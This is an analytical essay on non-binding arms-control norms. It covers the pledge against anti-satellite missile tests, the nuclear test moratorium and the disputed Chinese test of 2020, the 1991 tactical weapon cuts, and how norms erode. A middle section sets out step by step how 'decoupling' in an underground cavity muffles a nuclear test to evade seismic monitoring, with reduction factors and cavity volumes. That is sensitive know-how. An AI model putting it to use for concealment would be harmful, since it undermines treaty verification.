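The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2022) records how some delegations explained their committee votes. Cuba objected that the commitment had no legal force, covered only tests that create debris, did not ban the use of force in space, and promoted voluntary norms at the expense of a treaty. Sri Lanka abstained because the text dealt with a single kind of weapon and did not mention research, production or use. Among supporters, Mexico regretted that the text contained no express prohibition, and Israel rejected its reference to a legally binding instrument.

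Russia criticised such norms in the same meeting, when explaining its vote against a British proposal on responsible behaviour in space. It argued that Western states wanted to entrench rules that suited them and divert attention from a treaty against weapons in space. This is a reasonable complaint about a pledge that restrains missile tests but not orbiting interceptors, since the United States has more use for the interceptors than for the tests.

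Russia's position is less consistent than it sounds, because it promotes its own voluntary pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space. In the same meeting, the committee voted 123 to 50 for a Russian resolution supporting that pledge, with the United States and most of its allies against. Switzerland abstained and said that Russia's recent weapons tests did not fit the resolution's purpose. In November 2026, Russia and its military allies again described the pledge as a political commitment and urged others to join, according to Sputnik's *集安组织成员国坚守承诺 不首先在太空部署武器* (2026). Both sides therefore accept non-binding norms when those norms mainly restrain the other side.

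Many states, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, voted for both resolutions. They treated the two pledges as steps towards a treaty, or at least as compatible with one.

### Whether the pledge stopped any tests

The Secure World Foundation counted 37 followers in January 2025, and an October 2026 article by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, still put the number at about three dozen. More than a hundred governments have therefore voted to ask all states for a promise they have not made themselves, perhaps because they see no point in renouncing a weapon they do not have.

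Much the same doubt applies to the countries that did promise. When Britain and South Korea joined in October 2022, seven countries had made the pledge, and only the United States among them had shown that it could destroy a satellite, according to Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests*. The United States is still the only country in the group to have shown this. China, India and Russia, the other three countries that have destroyed satellites in tests, have not joined.

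This leaves the United States as the only country whose conduct the pledge could obviously have changed, and it had little reason to test again. It had already shown that the weapon worked and had not destroyed a satellite for 14 years. In April 2022 the Secure World Foundation welcomed the announcement, saying it "solidifies what has been implicit U.S. policy since 2008", according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). Downs and colleagues would call such a pledge shallow because it required little change in behaviour.

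Destructive anti-satellite missiles also have limited military use. Their debris threatens the attacker's satellites along with everyone else's, and a missile launch is easier to trace than jamming. Destroying one satellite achieves little against a fleet of thousands. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues on such grounds that a ban on these tests serves every state that uses space. If so, states have reason to stop testing even without a norm, which makes it harder to attribute their restraint to the pledge.

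No further destructive missile test had come to light by October 2026. ESA's breakdown of causes implies that two of the 90 or so break-ups in the ten years to the end of 2025 were deliberate, which matches the Indian and Russian tests. But five years without a test is weak evidence that the pledge works. There were four tests between 2007 and 2021, or roughly one every four years, and if tests came at random at that rate, a five-year gap would occur about one time in four. Eleven years passed between the American and Indian tests with no pledge in place. China rejects the pledge but has not destroyed another satellite since 2007, so its restraint must have some other cause.

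The best argument for the pledge is that it could later constrain states that gave up nothing by making it in 2022, because some of them may come to want the weapon they promised not to test. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that Britain's defence review of June 2025 suggested investing in ground-based and orbital weapons against satellites. Until then, Britain had been the only permanent member of the Security Council not actively seeking them. France's new space strategy also allows for means to disrupt or "neutralise" an opponent's capabilities. Neither plan requires a destructive missile test, since jammers, lasers and manoeuvring satellites could provide much of the capability. But if British or French officers ever ask for such a test, somebody in the government will have to explain why the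 country should break a public promise.

### Where American policy stands in 2026

The United States has not withdrawn its pledge, but its officials have stopped promoting it. In July 2026 an American delegate told a UN working group that Washington preferred voluntary rules and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out that none of them mentioned the pledge. The delegate called the 1967 Outer Space Treaty "essential and sufficient" and dismissed bans on particular technologies as unworkable. The year before, in a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) had urged members to move beyond what it called a narrow focus on binding measures.

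Congress has not made the pledge law either. In December 2022, Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions supporting the UN vote, but these lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later. Congress went further in 1985, when it barred American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union refrained from them. The next year, President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

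The Lowy Institute article suggests three reasons why there is currently no law. The Pentagon may not want to be constrained, Congress may have forgotten, or the White House may like a promise that it can drop. The evidence does not show which explanation is right. In May 2025 a Pentagon official warned Congress against "unworkable and disingenuous treaties or standards that constrain our freedom of action", but did not address a law on missile tests.

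A law against satellite-destroying missile tests would be unusually easy to write, since violations would be hard to dispute and the American government has already endorsed the rule. It would constrain a future president who wanted to answer a Russian or Chinese surprise, or planners who distrust a weapon they cannot fully test. Neither Washington nor its rivals have sought to make the rule binding, though it would demand less of them than any other on offer. This is a reason to doubt how much any of them wants binding rules.

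### What the pledge leaves open

The pledge still allows tests against empty points in space. Russia carried out several such tests with its Nudol missile before 2021, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. Engineers can learn much of what they need to know from these launches.

The pledge also does not cover weapons already in orbit. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile-defence system, later called Golden Dome, which is to include space-based interceptors. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, said that the United States already had weapons in orbit, the first such admission. Meink did not say what they do or whether they work by collision. The Outer Space Treaty's ban covers only weapons of mass destruction,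 so nothing suggests that these weapons are illegal. If one of them destroyed a target satellite in a test, the wording of the pledge would not forbid it because the test would not be "direct-ascent", although the debris would be just as harmful.

Close approaches between satellites raise a related problem, because a spacecraft with a robotic arm can remove debris or disable a rival's satellite, and no explicit rule requires its owner to keep a distance or give notice. In March 2025 American officers accused China of practising "dogfighting" with its satellites. Raju considers the word misleading, because China was manoeuvring five of its own spacecraft around each other and showed no sign of preparing for combat. The United States carried out similar exercises with Britain and France later that year. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reported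 in December that senior American defence officials had acknowledged a new phase of military rivalry in orbit.

The pledge also does not cover war, so a government that has made it may still fire a missile at an enemy's satellite. Samson and Brett (2026), who edit a yearly survey of anti-satellite weapons for the Secure World Foundation, found that countries are still developing destructive weapons but use only non-destructive ones, such as jammers, in current wars. This restraint goes well beyond what the pledge requires, and Russia shares it without having made the pledge.

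A UN working group that covers every kind of threat to space systems might close some of these gaps. It did not agree on an agenda until its second session, in July 2025. The deliberate destruction of spacecraft was still one of its topics on 6 July 2026, when the Iranian delegate addressed it (Sayyadnejad, 2026). The group has to reconcile states that want a treaty first with states that want voluntary rules. In 2025 the United States and Israel voted against even the General Assembly's long-standing annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space.

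## Nuclear restraint without a treaty in force: the testing moratorium and the 1991 arms cuts

The satellite pledge is only a few years old, and the United States gave up little to make it. Governments have refrained from nuclear test explosions for much longer, and some of them gave up a good deal to do so. Eight states carried out 2,056 nuclear tests between 1945 and 2017, but none of the five oldest nuclear powers has openly carried out one since 1996, even though the treaty banning all such tests has never entered into force. In 1991 American and Soviet leaders also agreed, through an exchange of speeches, to scrap thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Seismologists can check the test halt, at least for large explosions, but outsiders have never been able to count the short-range weapons.

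### The first moratorium, 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, this put Washington under great political pressure. Scientists from both sides then met to work out how to monitor a ban. The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October. Time magazine reported that they promised to stop for only one year, on condition that the Soviet Union set off no explosions that Western monitors could detect. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped, and the Western governments did not resume testing in response.

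In 1959 President Eisenhower extended the American halt by two months. According to Time, he overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which complained that the halt was delaying research on compact weapons. At the end of that year he declared the United States free to test again, but promised to give notice first. After that, the moratorium depended mainly on each side's expectation that the other would keep to it. Talks on a permanent ban had stalled over inspections, which Soviet leaders feared would expose how far they had exaggerated their arsenal, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

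France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began testing again without giving other governments time to prepare. It carried out 59 tests in four months, including the largest explosion ever set off. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks.

In *Working with the Adversary* (2023), CNA, an American defence research centre, classes this moratorium as a partial success that then failed. The yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* suggest that it mainly changed when states tested. Tests rose from 55 in 1957 to 116 in 1958 as governments hurried to finish before the halt. There were none in 1959 and three in 1960, all French, but then 71 in 1961 and 178 in 1962. The average for 1958 to 1962 was about 74 a year, higher than the 1957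 count or the average of about 67 for 1964 to 1968. The yearly number had already risen from 16 in 1954 to 55 in 1957, so the total would arguably have been higher still without the moratorium. But a moratorium that one side can end without notice gives the other a reason to keep its test sites ready, and the side that prepares in secret gains a head start.

### From a partial ban to the halts of the 1990s

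In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed by treaty to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, so they could agree without settling their dispute over inspections, which mainly concerned underground explosions. France and China did not join the treaty, and the United Nations dates their last atmospheric tests to 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the three signatory governments kept testing underground.

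In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotonnes, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. The Soviet Union tried to end testing by example and carried out no tests from August 1985 to February 1987. The United States did not follow, and tested 14 times in 1986. The Soviet Union then resumed testing.

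The lasting halt in nuclear testing began as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and a year later President Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium, which Russia kept extending. In 1992 the American Congress passed a law suspending testing, against President Bush's wishes. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin think tank SWP, the law allowed 15 more tests, but President Clinton chose not to use them. The law also let the United States resume testing if another state tested. Britain tested at the American site in Nevada, so the American halt stopped its tests too.

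France joined the halt in 1992 but broke it in 1995, when President Chirac announced a final series of up to eight tests. He ended the series after six, amid protests and consumer boycotts in many countries. French officials said they had the data they needed, so it is hard to tell how much the protests shortened the series. China kept testing during the other states' moratoria and stopped in July 1996, two months before governments began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT).

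The table combines test counts from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology* with dates from the Arms Control Association. For India and Pakistan, several explosions set off together count as one test.

| State | 1940s | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | Last confirmed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 188 | 428 | 232 | 155 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 23 September 1992 |
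| Soviet Union/Russia | 1 | 82 | 232 | 227 | 172 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 October 1990 |
| Britain | 0 | 21 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 26 November 1991 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 31 | 69 | 92 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 27 January 1996 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 29 July 1996 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 13 May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 May 1998 |
| North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 September 2017 |
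| All | 7 | 291 | 706 | 550 | 439 | 57 | 2 | 4 | |

As with Chinese commercial hacking, most of the fall in nuclear testing came before the commitment. States carried out 57 tests in 1984, 18 in 1990 and one in 1993, and negotiations on the CTBT began in 1994. The treaty therefore cannot have caused most of the decline. If it constrained anyone, it did so later, by keeping states from resuming tests.

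### A treaty that binds before it takes effect

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, which had nuclear technology when the treaty was negotiated, have all ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Nine have not ratified or no longer do. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The ninth, Russia, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be on an equal footing with Washington. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with opponents citing doubts about the reliability of untested weapons and the ability to detect cheating. By October 2026, 188 states had signed, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

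Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty has a legal duty not to defeat its object and purpose before it takes effect, unless the state has made clear that it does not intend to join. In September 2016 the five oldest nuclear powers said that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), and the UN Security Council recognised their statement in resolution 2310 (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026).

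The norm is therefore only partly voluntary. A Chinese, Russian or American test would probably be illegal, because all three states remain signatories of the test-ban treaty, and Russia's withdrawal of its ratification did not cancel its signature. A government can escape the duty fairly easily by announcing that it will not join, and some American critics of the treaty argue that the Senate's vote already released the United States. But a government that wants to leave lawfully must make that announcement first, whereas Eisenhower and Khrushchev were bound only by their own announcements.

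India and Pakistan provide a cleaner test of a voluntary norm, because they have not signed the test-ban treaty and have kept their own moratoria since 1998. India gave something up by not testing again, since a scientist who helped run its 1998 tests later said publicly that its hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its intended power. It also had a strong material reason not to test. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their restrictions, citing its moratorium among the commitments they relied on, so a new test would put its nuclear trade at risk.

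### Why the halt lasted

As a substitute for testing, US weapons laboratories combine records of past explosions with supercomputer models, powerful lasers and X-ray machines. SWP puts the cost at $10 billion to $16 billion a year. The laboratories also carry out subcritical experiments, in which explosives squeeze plutonium but the chain reaction dies out. The energy released is comparable to that of a tenth of a milligram of TNT. The treaty allows such experiments, and the United States has conducted 34 since 1992. The five oldest nuclear powers interpret the treaty as forbidding any explosion, however small, in which the chain reaction sustains itself.

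Stopping also preserved an American advantage. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, with poorer instruments. Because the reliability of a computer model depends on the data used to check it, China would learn more from each new test than the United States would. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025), a Defense News report, agreed that if Washington resumed full tests, others would follow and have a chance to catch up. Downs and colleagues would call the moratorium shallow for the United States, at least once its laboratories could do without tests, and deeper for China. China's restraint is therefore better evidence that the norm works, but China is also more likely to cheat.

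Large tests are also hard to hide. The CTBTO in Vienna, which prepares for the treaty's entry into force, already runs a worldwide network that detects vibrations in the ground, the oceans and the air, as well as radioactive particles and gases in the air. In February 2026, 307 of a planned 337 facilities were certified (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests. A government considering a test of several kilotonnes must therefore expect the world to know within hours.

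The effects of these reasons are hard to separate because they all favoured not testing after 1996. The norm did survive breaches by outsiders, though. India, Pakistan and North Korea tested between 1998 and 2017, which allowed the United States to resume testing under its own law, but successive presidents did not do so.

### How a muffled explosion could escape detection

Monitoring is much weaker for small explosions, particularly if a government takes trouble to hide them. Specialists call the main method "decoupling", and it works as follows:

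1. In an ordinary underground test, engineers pack the device tightly into rock. The explosion crushes and shakes the rock around it, and the shock travels outwards as seismic waves.
2. In a decoupled test, they set off the device inside a large cavity. The blast spreads out before it reaches the walls. The pressure there is then low enough for the rock to flex instead of shattering, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves.
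3. Seismologists estimate an explosion's power from the size of its waves. If the cavity weakens the waves thirtyfold, a 300-tonne explosion looks like a 10-tonne one.
4. An apparent 10 tonnes is far below the network's 500-tonne threshold. Perhaps only one or two stations record it clearly, which leaves analysts unable to fix its position or to tell it from a small earthquake or a mining blast.
5. Inspectors could settle the matter by visiting the site, but the treaty provides for inspections only after it enters into force.

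How much a cavity muffles an explosion depends on the rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that the greatest reduction on record was seventyfold, in salt. The study's estimate for harder rock was a 20- to 40-fold reduction. China's known test site, at Lop Nur in the north-western desert, lies in granite and similar rock.

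In theory, a thirtyfold reduction would let a 15,000-tonne test pass as a 500-tonne one, but the size of the cavity required prevents this in practice. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that hiding a 1,000-tonne test takes a cavity of about 33,500 cubic metres, roughly 20 metres in radius. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so hiding 15,000 tonnes would take about half a million cubic metres, dug deep underground without the spoil showing up on satellite images. A 300-tonne test would need about 10,000 cubic metres, or four Olympic swimming pools, which is well within a major power's means. Kitov adds that radioactive material may still seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

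According to the National Academies study, explosions under 100 tonnes can help weapons designers with safety checks and simple low-yield bombs, and explosions between 100 and 1,000 tonnes can help them improve the design of the implosion that sets off a warhead. So a state that cheats by testing below the threshold could gain useful knowledge, though it could not test a full-sized hydrogen bomb.

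### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day, US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out nuclear test explosions. He dated one to 22 June 2020 and said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests and was preparing others with yields of hundreds of tonnes. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its duties as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Eleven days later, assistant secretary Christopher Yeaw gave the time of the alleged 2020 test as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude as 2.75. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that Yeaw called it a "yield-producing"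 test but would not say how large it was.

The CTBTO confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but said that it could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the waves that compress the rock were strong compared with those that shake it sideways. Explosions often produce this pattern, but earthquakes can too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

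The 2020 signal was tiny by the standards of known tests. China's tests at Lop Nur in the 1990s registered magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to Dengler (2026) in *Not My Fault*, a newspaper column on earthquakes. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as hard as the 2020 event.

Faint signals are also common in the region. Before the exact time was public, Kitov searched three days of data from a wide area around the site for signals resembling those of past events. The search found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June, while the official bulletin listed just one. Two-thirds fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which points to mines and other industry. An analyst still needed to check the candidates, so they neither support nor undermine the American accusation, but they show how many small blasts and tremors go unlisted.

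Philipp Rombach, in a paper for SWP, is more inclined to believe Washington. He argues that two signals 12 seconds apart fit neither an earthquake nor ordinary mining, and that the second could be the cavity collapsing after the blast. He multiplies the State Department's apparent yield of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40, which gives 200 to 400 tonnes, and treats so large an explosion as a strong sign that it was nuclear.

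This last step is circular because the larger figure assumes that China muffled the explosion, which is part of what the argument has to prove. Without a cavity, the same signal fits a 10-tonne explosion, which chemical explosives could easily produce. The two positions that the CTBTO published do not support the collapse theory, because they are almost 60 kilometres apart, too far for one cavity. However, errors of tens of kilometres are quite possible with signals this weak, so the theory may still be correct.

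Satellite pictures have not resolved the dispute. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no indicators of a test on that day. Other analysts have documented new tunnels, boreholes and power lines at Lop Nur since 2020, but the United States and Russia have done similar building at their own test sites. American officials may hold better evidence that they do not want to reveal. China calls the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests, but has not explained what caused the signals.

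On the public evidence, a small secret test is possible but unproven. The accusation rests on a single faint event, and the accuser has its own reasons to make it. Inspectors with drilling equipment could look for a cavity and radioactive traces, but nobody can send them until nine more states ratify the treaty and it enters into force.

### The American order to test "on an equal basis"

President Trump had already put the moratorium in doubt. On 30 October 2025 he said he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the Pentagon, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy tests warheads, and does so routinely without nuclear explosions. Trump could have meant explosions, subcritical experiments or missile flight tests, and his vice-president and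 defence secretary did not clarify which. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon played down the possibility of explosions.

President Putin replied on 5 November that Russia did not intend to abandon its obligations under the CTBT, but would respond if the United States or another signatory tested. In September 2026 Maria Zakharova, a Russian foreign ministry spokesperson, called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium. Each government now says it will test only if another does. These promises are stable while everyone can see that nobody has tested, but become dangerous once one government believes, or finds it convenient to believe, that another has cheated.

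The United States could not resume testing quickly. SWP notes that under a Clinton-era directive, the government should be able to carry out a crude test within six to ten months and a fully instrumented one within two to three years. No such test had taken place by October 2026. On 30 September, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American warhead programme, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel. According to NNSA (2026), the aim was to improve detection of decoupled explosions. Researchers released tracer substances and measured the shock, sound and gases. The experiment had no nuclear yield and did not breach the norm, and better detection would make the norm easier to enforce. In its announcement, the agency nevertheless treated the Chinese test as established fact.

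No major power is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since China's in July 1996, and the last state to do so was North Korea in September 2017. The United States has accused both China and Russia of very small tests, but nobody has independently confirmed either accusation.

Inspections could begin before the treaty is in force. In October 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. The Biden administration had earlier invited observers from the other four oldest nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. Visits would do little to settle what happened in 2020 if China chose what visitors saw, though sensors near both test sites could make later cheating much harder.

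### The reciprocal arms cuts of 1991 and 1992

Short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield and include artillery shells, mines, bombs and missiles for use at sea. No treaty has limited their number. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land missiles, a little over 2,000 in all. He also withdrew some 500 tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make his own cuts depend on it.

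Gorbachev answered on 5 October, in the speech in which he also announced the test moratorium. He promised to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for short-range land missiles, and to take tactical weapons off ships and submarines. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, confirmed these pledges and promised that Russia would also destroy a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half of its nuclear warheads for air defence and half of its tactical bombs and missiles for aircraft.

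The Russian cuts were probably larger than the American ones, but no one outside Russia knows by how much. The Russian arms-control specialist Alexei Arbatov estimated that the Soviet Union had about 21,700 tactical warheads in 1991 and that the pledges covered about 13,700 of them. Other estimates put the starting total as low as 12,000. Russian officials later said that they had cut the stock by three-quarters, which would leave between 3,000 and about 5,400 warheads, depending on the starting total.

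The initiatives included no inspections, no exchange of data and no jointly agreed deadlines. Bush had reason to do without them, since the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate, and American officials were worried about who would control thousands of small, portable warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. By May 1992, almost certainly sooner than a treaty could have been concluded, the Russian army had brought the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics back to Russia. In July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete.

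It is less clear that the pledges constrained either government. American artillery shells and short-range missiles stationed in West Germany were meant for a war in central Europe. By 1991 Germany had reunited and the Soviet alliance had dissolved, so the shells would have landed on friendly countries. The United States would probably have withdrawn most of these weapons anyway. Moscow was short of money and had good reason to gather its scattered warheads in safer places. The exchange of pledges probably made the cuts faster and politically easier, because each leader could point to the other's cuts.

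The lack of checks mattered more once relations cooled. In 2004 a State Department official, Stephen Rademaker, said he was concerned that Russia had not fully kept its pledges on land-based weapons. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the pledges were goodwill gestures, not obligations, and that Russia had carried out most of them. In later compliance reports, the United States has accused Russia of not keeping all its pledges, and American officials estimate that it still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. Outsiders still cannot say whether Russia finished scrapping its nuclear artillery shells, although they can date every country's last large nuclear test to the day.

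Both governments have since moved away from parts of the 1991 bargain, and neither had to withdraw from a treaty or give the other notice to do so. In 2023 Russia announced that it had sent tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, which had given up its Soviet ones in 1992. The same year Congress told the Pentagon to develop a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, which would return such weapons to American attack submarines.

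## How norms weaken: breach, excuse and silence

Non-binding norms often fade without any announcement, as the pledges Washington and Moscow made in 1991 did. A norm erodes as states gradually stop expecting compliance. Outsiders cannot observe expectations directly, so they have to infer erosion from how often states breach the norm, what excuses they offer and how other states react.

### What counts as erosion

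A single breach does not by itself erode a norm. Many governments condemned the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998, and some imposed sanctions. The tests showed that the norm against testing did not bind every state, but they did not lead other governments to expect more tests.

A dispute over what a norm means need not weaken it. *Things we lost in the fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes disputes over whether a norm applies to a particular case, which leave the norm itself unquestioned, from disputes over whether the norm is right at all, which often weaken it if they go on for long. The paper's examples are the "responsibility to protect", the idea that outsiders should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities, and the ban on commercial whaling. Many states that objected to the 2011 intervention in Libya accepted the responsibility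 to protect but disputed how NATO had used it. Japan disputed the whaling ban itself, and in 2019 it left the whaling commission and resumed commercial hunting.

The two kinds of dispute can overlap. After 2001 American officials insisted that the United States did not torture prisoners, while their lawyers defined torture so narrowly that it excluded waterboarding. Formally they disputed only how the ban on torture applied, but their definition greatly reduced the protection it gave prisoners.

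States may also drop a norm because they have adopted another. When the European Space Agency cut the time that dead satellites may stay in orbit from 25 years to five, the new limit replaced the old one, but concern about debris had not declined.

*Why international norms disappear sometimes* (Panke and Petersohn, 2012) explains that a norm can collapse when some states break it, others fail to punish them, and still more conclude that they can break it too. One of its cases is the rule that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its crew is safe. The main naval powers confirmed this rule in 1936. Germany abandoned it early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg judges declined to base Admiral Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law, partly because Britain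 and the United States had fought in the same way.

Percy and Sandholtz reply in *Why norms rarely die* that this norm and others that scholars have pronounced dead are still alive, although compliance rises and falls, interpretations shift, and states add exceptions. The disagreement is partly about measurement. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) explains that scholars reach competing conclusions about the same norm because some judge it by its legal status, some by compliance, and some by how widely states endorse it. The submarine rule, for example, seems to have died in 1941 if judged by the number of ships sunk, but it still appears in today's naval manuals.

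### Three signs to look for

| Sign | The norm is probably holding | The norm is probably eroding |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of breach | Few breaches, although states have had reasons and chances to commit them | Breaches spread to states that used to comply |
| Excuse | The state denies the act, or claims an exception that others recognise | The state says that the norm is wrong or no longer applies to it |
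| Response | Other states object, including the offender's friends | Only rivals object, or nobody does |

One attack that a government openly defends may damage a norm more than several that governments deny. If a government's hackers shut down a foreign hospital and the government denies it, the next attacker cannot use the case to justify its own attack, because no state has claimed a right to do such things. The denial also makes it awkward for the government to defend a similar attack later. If the government instead says that any hospital treating soldiers is a fair target, and other governments do not object, the next attacker can cite the case as a precedent.

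Some justifications, however, support a norm. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by an exception within it, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule". A state that pleads self-defence, for example, accepts that it needs an excuse for using force. Justifications weaken a norm when they deny that any excuse is needed, or when they stretch an exception until it covers almost anything.

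Denial protects a norm less well when it becomes routine. If everyone knows who carried out a long series of cyber attacks, and the accused state keeps denying them with few consequences, other states may stop expecting governments to follow the norm, even if they still expect them to support it publicly.

Silence is the hardest sign to read. Stimmer, in *The Politics of International Norms*, treats it as indecision while several readings of a norm are still competing. Once one reading is about to prevail, she counts silence as tacit approval, because a state that disagrees has a strong reason to speak up or risk being bound by a precedent. It helps if an institution has to respond to breaches. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, argues from the history of the torture ban that breaches can develop a norm when international institutions deal with them. Most non-binding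 norms have no such institution. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, found that states tend to challenge norms by breaking them when the norms are not part of a system of international negotiation.

### The norm against using nuclear weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. No treaty that the nuclear powers have joined forbids such use outright, although the laws of war would make most imaginable uses illegal. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that use would generally be unlawful, but that it could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake.

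Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain American decisions about using nuclear weapons. She compares the cases of Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. The Soviet Union could do little to strike the United States during the Korean War, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, yet American leaders did not use theirs in either war. Tannenwald traces how officials gradually came to see nuclear weapons as different in kind from others, until by 1991 they hardly considered using them. The best evidence that the norm mattered is that some leaders resented it. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They would have had no reason to want this if the taboo had not constrained them.

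Other explanations fit many of the same facts. In 1990 Colin Powell, then the highest-ranking American officer, had planners work out how to destroy a single Iraqi armoured division in the desert with nuclear weapons, and they found it would take a considerable number of small ones. A 1967 study for the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would be of little use in Vietnam and might invite nuclear attacks on American bases. The political scientist T.V. Paul prefers the term "tradition" of non-use, which leaders follow because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent. If Paul is right, the norm still constrains leaders, but they could abandon it if the stakes were high enough.

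### What survey experiments found

If the taboo were absolute, ordinary people would reject nuclear weapons even where they worked better than the alternatives. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested this on a sample of about 750 Americans. Respondents read a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a remote site in Syria, then chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike. Both strikes had the same civilian death toll, and the nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success. Only the conventional strike's chance of success varied between versions of the story.

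Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), which reports a survey from July 2015. In the survey's scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. Respondents could continue the ground war and lose 20,000 more American soldiers, or bomb Iran's second-largest city, Mashhad, to force a surrender. The bombing described varied between groups of respondents.

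| Study | What respondents read | Share preferring the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, Syria | Nuclear strike, as likely to succeed as a conventional one (90 percent each) | about 19% |
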